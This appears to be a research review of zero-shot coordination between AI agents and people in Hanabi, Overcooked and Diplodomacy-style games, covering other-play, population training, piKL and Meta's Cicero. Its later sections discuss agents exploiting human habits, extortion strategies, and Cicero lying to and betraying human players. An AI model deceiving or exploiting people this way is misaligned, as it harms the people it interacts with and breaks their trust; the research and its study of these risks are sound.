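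This is real transfer, since the other-play agent had never trained with a person or with human data. But its score was only slightly above the average of about 15 that people achieved with a hand-coded agent in an earlier study. The cross-play scores also overstated how well agents would do with people. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but scored less than half as much with people.

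### What shuffling can't remove

Other-play requires the designer to know a game's symmetries before training starts. This is easy in Hanabi, but Gessler and colleagues had to work out which ingredients were interchangeable in their kitchens, and the answer varied with the layout. In the kitchen with the recipe button, other-play raised the cross-play score from −55 to about 4, while its agents scored 122 with their own copies.

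Some private codes also survive the shuffling. One other-play agent in Hanabi used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours leaves this rule intact, but a person or an agent from another run would have no way to know it.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a flaw in the objective itself. Suppose one run learns that any colour hint means "play your fifth card", and another learns that it means "play your first card". Both rules still work however the colours are shuffled. If they also earn the same score, other-play does not favour either, and the two agents will misread each other's hints. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain the gap of more than 8 points between other-play's score with copies and its cross-play score in the version without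 card prediction.

They repair the method by adding a rule that breaks ties between solutions the same way in every run, and they prove that this is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues framed it. But designers have to agree on the rule in advance, and a human player won't know it. The rule can also be as arbitrary as the codes that other-play was supposed to prevent.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a way to avoid specifying the symmetries. They give agents a large bonus during training for keeping their choices random. After training, each agent always takes its most likely action. They prove that, in an idealized version of the training, a large enough bonus makes every run arrive at the same strategy, and that this strategy treats symmetrical options alike. In Hanabi, their agents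 scored almost as well in cross-play as with their own copies. In some other games, a bonus this large leads every run to the same very poor strategy.

People may also dislike a partner that scores well. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, a 2025 study of Hanabi partners, gives an other-play agent as its example of a partner that scores highly among AI agents but that people rate poorly. It cites a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues, in which people rated a learned partner lower than one that followed hand-written rules. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that people consider rule-based agents better teammates, even though learned agents outperform them. The rule-based agents use conventions that people already know.

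### Taking hints literally

Off-belief learning, which a different group led by Hu introduced in 2021, limits what an agent can read into its partner's past moves. It starts by training the agent to interpret each hint as if it came from a partner who moves at random. A hint of "red" from such a partner shows which cards are red but not which card to play, so a private code can't form.

The agent can still learn to give useful hints. For example, it can name a card's colour when that is all a partner needs to see that the card comes next in its stack. The trained agent then replaces the random player as the imaginary partner for a second level of training, and each later level uses the agent from the level before. At each level, agents can infer a little more from a hint, and separate runs tend to add the same inferences. The method takes a lot of computation because it trains one level after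 another and has to simulate many games that never took place.

K-level reasoning has a similar structure. A level-0 player moves at random, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, and each higher level responds to the one below. Hu and colleagues tried it in Hanabi while developing other-play, but it didn't produce high cross-play scores. The lever game shows why. Against a partner who picks one of the ten levers at random, a 1.0 lever earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09. The level-1 player therefore picks one of the nine 1.0 levers arbitrarily, and every higher level copies that choice.

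Dizdarević and colleagues compared several of these methods using their human proxies for Hanabi, in games where a third mistake reduces the score to zero. In the two-player game, off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points without any human data, close to the 22.76 that the proxies scored with their own copies. An agent trained with a model of human play built from fewer than 2,000 games averaged 19.41. Other-play averaged 13.91 and ordinary self-play 10.16. Half of the other-play agent's games ended with 19 points or more, so its low average came from many very bad games.

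### Agents that already know human conventions

Most recently, in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that play cooperative games. The models could test a program only by having it play with a copy of itself, but they were told to make it work well with programs written independently by others. In the recipe-button kitchen where self-play agents score −55 in cross-play, programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 134 points both with their own copies and in cross-play.

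For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues used the proxies from Dizdarević and colleagues, along with a second bot that follows a written set of conventions popular with online players. The table gives average scores for some of the agents.

| Hanabi agent | Own copy | Cross-play | Human proxies | Convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a large bonus for randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
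| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by a program from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The large bonus for randomness raises the cross-play score by almost 9 points but lowers the score with the human proxies by about 2. The training runs have all learned habits that are compatible with each other but still unfamiliar to human players.

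The agents in the last row combine both approaches by learning through self-play with a penalty for departing from the moves of a program that follows the human conventions. They score higher with the convention bot than the 21.05 that the bot averages with its own copy. Self-play can thus improve an agent's skill without creating a private code, if something else determines what the signals mean.

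Language models have an advantage because they have learned a lot about games and conventions from human writing. This doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens in the benchmark, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods on that benchmark in cross-play. However, models that have read much of the same text may make the same arbitrary choices, which would help them in cross-play but not necessarily in play with people.

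Greater capability doesn't remove private conventions by itself, so what the designer asks for still matters. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models to maximize the score with copies instead, the more capable models scored higher with copies but also had a larger gap between those scores and their cross-play scores.

All of these partners were programs. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate test of their proxies would be play with people. In an earlier test with people, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared experts, who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours, with two agents trained on human games. The results suggest that people's conventions can also fail with outsiders. The agents did better than the experts when paired with a wide range of strangers. The experts did better when paired with other experts, although there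 were few games in each group.

### Private codes and manipulation

If a person can't read a signal, it can't mislead them in the way the agent learned. Suppose two copies have learned that "red" means "play your newest card", and one of them then plays a game where it profits from its partner's mistakes. It could get its copy to play the wrong card by giving a red hint at the wrong moment. The same hint would only tell a person which of their cards are red. Skill at lying in a private code should therefore not transfer to people.

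The person may still end up with a false belief. Someone used to treating a hint as advice to play a card could easily misread an agent whose hint means "discard it". But in the Hanabi experiments, such a misunderstanding lowers the agent's score as much as the person's, and training never rewarded the agent for causing it. The games that people lost with the self-play agent are evidence that people were confused, not that the agent had any useful control over what they believed.

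This protection can wear off, because people learn an agent's habits as they play, and someone who has come to rely on a code can be deceived through it. The remedies for private conventions remove the protection from the start. An agent that uses signals as people do has a skill it would need to deceive them, even though a fully shared reward gives it no reason to. An unreadable code can also be useful against people, since two copies could use it to cooperate at the expense of a third player who doesn't understand their signals.

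An agent can also influence people without any signals. The self-play agents in the ring-shaped kitchen had never trained with people, yet they made people give way by repeatedly walking into them.

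## Training against a varied population of partners

The self-play agents that collided with people in the ring-shaped kitchen had trained only with copies that circled it in the same direction. Training an agent with many different partners addresses this directly. Other-play varies the partner only by relabelling the game according to symmetries the designer already knows, while a population can also include slow cooks, clumsy cooks and cooks that never carry dishes.

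The designer first builds a set of K partners and freezes them, so that they stop learning. A new agent then trains with one of them at a time. If J(A, B) is the average score when A plays with B, the new agent looks for the strategy π that maximizes its average score over the whole set:

(1/K) × [J(π, π₁) + J(π, π₂) + … + J(π, π_K)]

A frozen partner never adjusts to the agent, so the agent can raise its score only by adjusting to the partner. Suppose the cat-and-dog game lasts ten rounds, and half of the frozen guessers take red to mean cat and half take it to mean dog. A signaller that always uses one code earns 100 points with one half and loses 100 with the other, for an average of zero. A signaller with a memory can try a code in the first round, see whether the guess was right and then use the partner's code. It averages zero in the first round and earns 10 points in each of the other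 nine, for an average total of 90. Training on the average score therefore rewards an agent for working out what kind of partner it has.

Papers on cooperation often call training against varied partners "population-based training", but Max Jaderberg and colleagues gave that name in 2017 to a method for tuning a learning algorithm's settings, such as how fast it learns. Many networks train in parallel with different settings, and from time to time the weaker ones copy the stronger ones and try slightly altered settings. The method also works for tasks that involve no partner.

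### Ways to make partners differ

The simplest way to get varied partners is to train agents that differ only in their random starting point. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 such agents by self-play in the cooking game. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, uses three versions of each agent: the untrained network, a version that had reached half its final reward, and the finished agent. The separate runs produce different habits, and the three versions provide different levels of skill without extra training.

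Training with partners of different skill levels made a large difference. An agent trained with all the versions averaged 10.6 deliveries a game with a human proxy, while one trained with only the finished agents averaged 4.7. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. This fits the earlier finding by Carroll, Shah and colleagues that self-play agents do badly with people partly because they play as if their partner were efficient.

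Strouse and colleagues also trained a group of agents together. This produced little variety, because agents that share a score and keep playing together tend to adopt the same habits.

Separate runs can also happen to learn the same habits, so Maximum Entropy Population training rewards the partners for variety. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. A choice that is always the same has 0 bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The bonus depends on the entropy of the population's average behaviour. If two partners reach a fork and both always go left, the bonus is zero. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, their average behaviour is an even split, which has 1 bit of entropy. But two partners that each toss a coin also average an even split and get the same bonus. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) write the population's entropy in *PopGen* as the partners' average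 randomness plus the amount by which they disagree. Rewarding entropy may therefore produce some erratic partners along with the distinct ones.

The agent also practices more with the partners it does worst with. With four partners and the setting that Teiletche and colleagues used, it plays with the hardest partner in 40% of games and the easiest in 10%.

CoMeDi, a method from 2023, trains partners one after another. Each new partner earns a reward for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier partner it plays best with. It could earn this reward through sabotage, by cooperating with its copy and deliberately failing with anyone else. To discourage this, some games start with the new partner playing alongside the earlier one, then switch to two copies of the new partner, which have to score well from that point.

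Designers can also give partners odd preferences. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) used partners with hidden rewards for particular events. One loses points for staying in the same place, another gains points for it, and a third pays a large penalty for picking up a dish. The idea comes from Hidden-Utility Self-Play, a 2023 method.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes State Blocking, a method that penalizes a partner for getting near a chosen situation in the game, so the partner has to find another way to do the job. The method picks situations that a cook in the game can hardly avoid, such as picking up a plate, less often as training goes on.

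Kang and colleagues tested this in a game where four agents start at the centre of a grid and each has to reach a different one of four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies and 77 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 and 236. Their cross-play score was low because a population built from ten runs can't cover all 24 arrangements. State Blocking agents scored 982 and 957.

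Two other methods avoid training a separate network for every partner. GAMMA learns from recorded games to summarize a partner's style as a short list of numbers. It can then generate a new partner from a new list. If the recordings come from people, the method is no longer free of human data. E3T trains the agent with a copy of itself that makes some moves at random, and has the agent predict its partner's moves.

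### Varying the kitchen instead

Most of these methods train a separate agent for each kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead train one agent only with its own copy, but in kitchens that a program generates at random from about 10¹⁷ possibilities.

Jha and colleagues first tried this in a small game where two players must enter different goal squares. An agent trained with a varied population can learn to go up when its partner goes down, but it fails if the squares move. Similarly, in the cooking game, agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play or E3T in a single kitchen scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

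Training in new kitchens prepares an agent for new partners partly because the agent can't memorize a route through a kitchen it will never see again, so it is less likely to settle on an arbitrary one. It also has to learn habits that are useful nearly everywhere, such as keeping out of the other cook's way. Consistent with this result, Gessler and colleagues recovered most of the lost cross-play score in the original kitchens just by starting training from more varied positions.

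But training in varied kitchens doesn't remove conventions entirely. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in a game where two agents have to meet at one of two goals. The agents could handle new goal positions but did worse with partners from other training runs. Agents trained this way also differed in the ring-shaped kitchen, where some tended to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

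Zhang and colleagues used these differences to build a population. They trained six agents in varied kitchens, kept an early, middle and late version of each, and trained a new agent with all 18 in varied kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it couldn't do well without anticipating its partner's move. In the meeting game, when both the partner and the goal positions were new, it scored about twice as much as an agent whose training varied only the positions.

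### When nobody in the population does the other job

Teiletche and colleagues show that an agent can fail badly when its training partners all play alike. In their version of the cooking game, a cook has to put onions in a pot, start the pot, fetch a dish, scoop up the soup and serve it. The team earns a reward for each step. They trained an agent with four self-play partners, then paired it with four hand-coded cooks it had not trained with.

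One of these cooks only loads onions, so the agent needs to start the pot and serve the soup. It never does either, though it fetches a dish 22 times in an average game. Another cook fetches dishes and serves soup but won't handle onions. With this partner, the agent doesn't load any onions either, so there is never any soup to serve and the team scores zero.

The four training partners explain this. In games between copies of policies trained the same way, about 80% of the recorded steps were fetching onions or loading them, and almost none were serving. The agent therefore had little reason to learn to handle onions itself. Adding half-trained versions of the partners, as in Fictitious Co-Play, didn't help, because these did the same job less well. (This population came from four runs, though, compared with 32 in the original method.)

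Teiletche and colleagues propose an alternative, PopGen, which uses a language model to generate the partners. Google's Gemini 3 Flash describes different ways of playing, such as specializing in loading onions, and then writes a program for each one. Another model reviews sample games and suggests corrections. Writing a partner as a program took about 8 seconds on average, compared with 48 minutes to train one on a reward that the language model had written.

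| Agent's training partners | Average score with the four hand-written cooks | Average score with its worst cook |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 63 | 0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 41 | 0 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 34 | 2 |
| CoMeDi | 86 | 11 |
| PopGen | 121 | 31 |

The PopGen agent loads onions when its partner serves, and serves when its partner loads onions. When the training population had only one or two distinct partners, every agent failed completely with at least one of the four cooks. With three or more, the worst scores rose sharply. But results varied a lot between training runs, and CoMeDi scored much higher than PopGen with the cook who fetches dishes and serves (141 points to 53). Teiletche and colleagues haven't tested PopGen with people and say such a study is still necessary.

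### Trials with people

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play with agents trained by four methods. People scored significantly higher with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained through self-play, alongside other learning agents, or with a model of human play. They also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent. The result is weaker evidence against using human data than it looks, because the model of human play came from only half of the five games recorded for each kitchen.

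Five trials from 2025 and 2026 tested newer agents in the same cooking game. For one of them, *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) kept the partner population fixed and changed only the agent. This agent chooses among several skills, and a bonus in training keeps the skills distinct.

| Trial | People | What each person played | Scores with the new agent |
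|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | 200-step games in one of two kitchens | Higher than with Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001), lower than with E3T |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 60-second games with seven agents in five kitchens | Highest in all five kitchens (p < 0.001) |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 24 | Two sessions of about 20 minutes, one with each of two agents | Higher in all five kitchens, for example 118 to 80 |
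| Wang and colleagues | 36 | 32 rounds in one kitchen, eight in a row with each of four agents | 63.5 a round, compared with 53.0 for the next best |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 200-step games with six agents in one of two kitchens | Significantly higher than with any of the other five |

Unlike E3T, which had trained in both test kitchens, Jha and colleagues' agent had trained in neither. People still rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and it bumped into them least often. A version with some extra training in the test kitchen got significantly better ratings than E3T (p < 0.01). Jha and colleagues suggest that accommodating a person can lower the score when the person's plan is poor. An agent that works around people may therefore score higher than one that people like.

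Wang and colleagues designed their agent to learn about a partner over several games. They trained 36 partners with hidden preferences, along with a best response to each. They then trained a network to predict what the best response would do, given recent games with that partner. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, but its behaviour changes as it plays more games. When the researchers switched it from one artificial partner to another, it took one to six games to recover.

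When playing with people, it scored 10.5 points a round more than Maximum Entropy Population, about half the value of one soup, and the margins of error overlap (±9.5 and ±5.1). Participants' preferences were clearer, with 18 of the 36 choosing it as their best partner and eight choosing the runner-up.

In that trial, scores with artificial partners did not predict scores with people well. With artificial partners in the same kitchen, Hidden-Utility Self-Play averaged 41.1 points, Maximum Entropy Population 40.3, the new agent 38.3, and a program that only imitated the best-response agents 26.2. With people, the imitator scored 51.0 and Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 40.5.

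A similar mismatch appears between studies. In the trial by Jha and colleagues, people scored highest with E3T, then with Cross-Environment Cooperation and then with Fictitious Co-Play. Kang and colleagues found the reverse order in cross-play in one of the two kitchens used in that trial, where E3T scored 38, Cross-Environment Cooperation 52 and Fictitious Co-Play 107. The two groups trained their agents for very different lengths of time, so this comparison is only suggestive.

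The trial by Ahmad and colleagues shows that a varied population isn't enough on its own. Both of their agents trained with the same 16 partners, yet average scores with people were between 30% and 75% higher with the new one, depending on the kitchen. (The paper puts the improvement at 22% to 47%, which doesn't match the averages in its own table.)

To test whether their agent distinguishes between partners, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the agent's internal activity whether its artificial partner was an early, middle or late version. In games with people, the players that the classifier labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, although the labels matched experience only loosely.

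The agent also adjusts its play to its partner's skill. In one situation in the ring-shaped kitchen, it is holding an onion, and the nearer pot needs two onions while the farther pot needs one. With a skilled artificial partner, the agent tends to put the onion in the nearer pot, which the partner can then fill. With an unskilled one, it tends to walk to the farther pot and complete the soup itself.

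The trials are good evidence that varied training improves play with strangers, even without human data. Strouse, Jha, Kang and their colleagues all tested a plain self-play agent, and the varied method did better with human partners each time. It is less clear which kind of variety works best, because each group compared its new method with its own versions of older ones. Kang and colleagues also tuned theirs separately for each kitchen, and Zhang and colleagues left out E3T, the method that had scored highest with people in the trial by Jha and colleagues.

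None of the five newer trials had two people play together for comparison, so they don't measure how far the agents fall short of a human partner. The tasks are also narrow. A game lasts a few minutes at most, the players can't talk, both can see the whole kitchen, and everything that helps one helps the other.

### Could the same flexibility be used against people?

Population training rewards an agent for recognizing a partner's habits and choosing the best response to them. When the two share a score, the best response is to help. In a competitive game where the agent is rewarded for its own score, the same procedure trains it to exploit the other player.

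Suppose the population consists of three rock-paper-scissors players, one always playing rock, one paper and one scissors. An agent that plays ten rounds against one of them can learn its habit from the first round and win the other nine. The agent averages 9 points per ten-round game, while equilibrium play averages zero. The calculation is the same as in the cat-and-dog example, except that the agent exploits a habit instead of sharing a code.

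An agent that has learned to recognize weak partners in a kitchen might need less training to exploit weak opponents. Zhang and colleagues' agent already behaves differently with skilled and unskilled partners, and it predicts people's movements better than chance.

There are also reasons to doubt that the skill would carry over to manipulating people. The agent has learned helpful responses and would need further training with a different reward to learn harmful ones. The cooking game also gives it no way to lie. People have every reason to work around a mistake the agent makes in the kitchen, but they would change a habit if they noticed an opponent exploiting it. And artificial partners who stand still or avoid dishes may have little in common with people who trust too easily or give in under pressure.

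No study has tested whether an agent that learned flexibility in a cooperative game can use it to exploit people. Jha and colleagues write that it is neither clear nor well studied whether an approach like theirs could produce a machine able to harm people it has never met. Researchers have used a population to train an agent for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and lies, but that agent practised deception from the start.

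A direct test could use the existing kitchens to compare an agent trained with varied partners to one trained by plain self-play. Both would get the same short period of extra training in a version where only the cook who delivers a soup gets the points. If the first agent then took more points from people than the second, and did so by anticipating their habits rather than by cooking faster, its cooperative training would have made it better at exploiting them.

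## Mixed-motive games: planning tied to a model of human play

In mixed-motive games such as bargaining, self-play can settle on an equilibrium that people reject because they care about more than the reward the copies trained on or are used to other ways of cooperating.

### Offers that only a copy accepts

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 in whole dollars, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose two copies learn this game by trial and error, with money as the only reward. The responder gets $1 by accepting an offer of $1 and nothing by refusing it, so it learns to accept. The proposer then learns to offer $1 and keep $9. Neither copy can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

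People often refuse such offers because they would rather lose a dollar than accept a split they consider unfair. Suppose a person accepts $1 a quarter of the time and always accepts $4. The trained proposer will average $2.25 by offering $1, but it could get $6 by offering $4. The trained responder has the opposite problem, because it will take $1 from a person who keeps $9.

An even split can also be an equilibrium. If the responder refuses anything below $5, the proposer does best to offer $5. But while it is learning, the proposer sometimes tries lower offers, and a copy rewarded only with money learns to accept them. Self-play therefore tends to remove the refusals that make fair offers worthwhile.

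### People who punish extortion

The repeated prisoner's dilemma allows a less obvious way of taking an unfair share. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a program without being told what kind of opponent they faced. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, both players earned 30 euro cents if they both cooperated and 10 cents if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the other player nothing.

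Two of the four programs were extortionate, using a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson had discovered mathematically. The harsher one cooperated 69% of the time after a round in which both players had cooperated, and 54% of the time after a round in which it alone had defected. Otherwise it always defected. Over a long game, this makes the program's average gain above 10 cents a round three times the person's. The person still earns the most by always cooperating, which would bring the program about 37 cents a round and the person 19. The other two programs were generous, rewarding cooperation about as strongly, but were not designed to earn more than the person.

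The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but they averaged only 19 and 21 cents a round, while the generous programs averaged about 24. People cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones. When a person cooperated 10 percentage points less often against the harsher extortionate program, the program earned 2.9 cents less a round and the person earned 1.1 cents less.

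Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students withheld cooperation only because they hadn't worked out that it paid. They note that the generous programs were equally complicated, and people learned to cooperate with them. More than half of the participants also said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

A later experiment found conditions in which extortion earns more than generosity. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested the same harsh extortioner and a generous program on 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. When students didn't know, the generous program earned more, even over 500 rounds. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When they knew and played 500 rounds, the extortioner averaged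 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26, where constant mutual cooperation would bring 3. Students cooperated about equally often with both.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine. If so, telling people they are dealing with an AI system could make them easier to extort, though the effect took hundreds of rounds to appear. When the extortioner is another person, partners resist. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners earned less than generous ones until the researchers added a €10 bonus.

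None of these programs learned its strategy through self-play, and two extortioners playing each other would end up defecting and earning 10 cents a round. The experiments are evidence that a strategy that works on anyone who maximizes their own earnings can fail with people who will pay to punish it.

### Diplomacy without conversation

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding the armies and fleets of a European power. They compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. If nobody does, a common scoring rule squares each player's number of centres and divides the result by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3%.

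In Diplomacy, only one player can win outright, but players need one another's help to make much progress. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the move that player makes. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn and are free to break their promises. In the "no-press" version, they can't send messages, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

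Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play. They first tested the method in a two-player version, France against Austria. Top human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before their official games. It still averaged 78% over 26 games, after a correction for luck. (Like KataGo, it had holes: a program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of the time.)

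The same method gave much worse results in the seven-player game. A single DORA agent averaged a score of 11% when playing with six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games. A single SearchBot averaged 1.1% with six copies of DORA. Apparently, each group had its own way of cooperating, and the lone agent couldn't join in. Even two DORA agents from separate training runs each scored below 8% when playing with six copies of the other.

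DORA did similarly against real people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament in which DORA's score averaged 13% over 50 games, ranking it 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five. That is close to an equal share among seven players, so DORA wasn't helpless, but it was far less dominant than in the two-player version.

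Starting self-play from a network that imitates people helps only temporarily. In the same study, an agent that started this way drifted away from human play as training continued, because its reward gave it no incentive to stay close.

### The cost of departing from human play

A remedy is to charge the agent for departing from human habits every time it plans a move. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced this method for Diplomacy under the name piKL. It starts with a human prior, a network trained to predict what people do. Let τ(a) be the probability that the prior gives to action a, u(a) the action's expected payoff, and π(a) the probability with which the agent will choose it. The agent looks for the π that maximizes

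Σ π(a)·u(a) − λ·Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the agent's expected payoff. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from τ. It is zero if the agent acts exactly as people do, and it grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely choose. λ sets how much this divergence counts against the payoff.

At the maximum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. Adding probability to action a changes the total at a rate of

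u(a) − λ·(log(π(a)/τ(a)) + 1)

so this rate must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a)·exp(u(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent thus takes each action's human probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's payoff.

Suppose people choose between a familiar action with a reward of 0 and a better action with a reward of 1, and they choose the familiar one 90% of the time. The familiar action's weight is 0.9 whatever λ is, because exp(0) is 1. The better action's weight depends on λ.

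| λ | Weight of the better action | How often the agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 2,203 | 99.96% |

At λ = 0.5, the 45% mixture totals 0.25 after the penalty. Copying people exactly would total 0.10, and always choosing the better action would total −0.15 because its penalty would exceed its payoff.

In a game, u(a) also depends on what the other players do. The algorithm therefore predicts what every player will do, calculates each player's payoffs from the predictions for the others, and applies the formula. It repeats these steps, averaging over the rounds. Jacob and colleagues prove that this converges to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

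This favours conventions that people already use, since a private code would require actions with a very low τ(a). It doesn't make the agent fair, because if people in the training data often betray weak allies, the prior includes betrayal too.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method against other programs and on records of human games. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves in no-press Diplomacy as accurately as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitator. With a weaker tie to human play (λ = 0.001), it scored slightly higher and predicted human moves better than the same planning with no tie.

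### Diplodocus against people

The 2022 study by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues added self-play to this method to train an agent called Diplodocus. To predict other players, Diplodocus uses a range of values for λ, which covers both players who stay close to human habits and players who care mostly about payoffs. For its own moves it uses a very small λ, so it mostly looks for the most profitable reply to the human-like play it predicts.

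The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. In each game, one program played with six people, who knew a program was playing but not which player it was. One of the programs, BRBot, had learned a best response to a network that only imitates people.

| Agent | Average score with people (± one standard error) |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (stronger tie to human play in training) | 27% ± 4% |
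| Diplodocus-Low (weaker tie) | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA (no human data) | 13% ± 3% |

The tournament gap between DORA and the Diplodocus agents is large, but the results are too uncertain to show whether Diplodocus is stronger than BRBot. In games among programs, where there was more data, the two Diplodocus agents averaged 28% and 29%, while BRBot averaged 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot had learned to rely on blunders that its imitation network makes but real people mostly don't.

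Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Diplodocus still made moves that people don't expect. A player quoted in *AI Finds A Way* recalls it moving into one of Austria's home centres early in a game, which players often treat as an act of war. The penalty discourages unusual moves, but when λ is small, a good enough payoff outweighs it.

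These results show that skill from self-play can work on people in a mixed game if human data keeps it compatible with their habits. They don't show manipulation. Diplodocus could mislead people only through its moves, and the researchers didn't measure whether it did. (A human model can also help an agent steer people, but that takes a different objective.)

### How Cicero negotiated

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy and negotiates in English. Bakhtin and colleagues built it from a planner, a language model and a set of filters.

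The planner predicts every player's orders with a version of piKL. The human prior in piKL depends on the conversation, so a message can change the plan. In one example, Cicero plays France and has offered England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England demands that Cicero also give up two valuable positions, the planner rejects the demand because accepting it would leave Cicero too exposed.

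The planner then gives the language model an "intent", a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero's orders are the ones it currently plans to play. For the other player, the planner picks the orders that are best for Cicero among those the player is reasonably likely to choose. For example, if the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with Italy's help, the language model might write a message asking Italy for support there.

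The language model had learned to write these messages from 40,408 human games containing almost 13 million messages. To label each message with an intent, the researchers used a network trained only on situations where players didn't seem to be lying.

Finally, the filters discard messages that look nonsensical, contradict the intent or would harm Cicero's position. To check for harm, Cicero estimates how the other players would respond to a message and how well its planned orders would then work. This check tends to block messages that would warn a player Cicero plans to attack.

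Cicero learned through self-play how valuable different positions are and which moves work, with a penalty for straying from human play. Its copies didn't exchange messages during this training, because simulating the conversations would have taken a very large amount of computation. The researchers relied instead on human moves, which already reflect the agreements people reach by talking. Cicero therefore learned dialogue from human data and was never rewarded for sending a message that fooled a copy.

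Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, which put it in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The players didn't know they were facing a program, and only one later mentioned suspecting it.

### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". After examining the game records, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) concluded in *AI Deception* that Cicero was "an expert liar".

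In Park and colleagues' main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero planned the betrayal before making the promise. In other games, Cicero made agreements and later broke them. After a technical failure kept it offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

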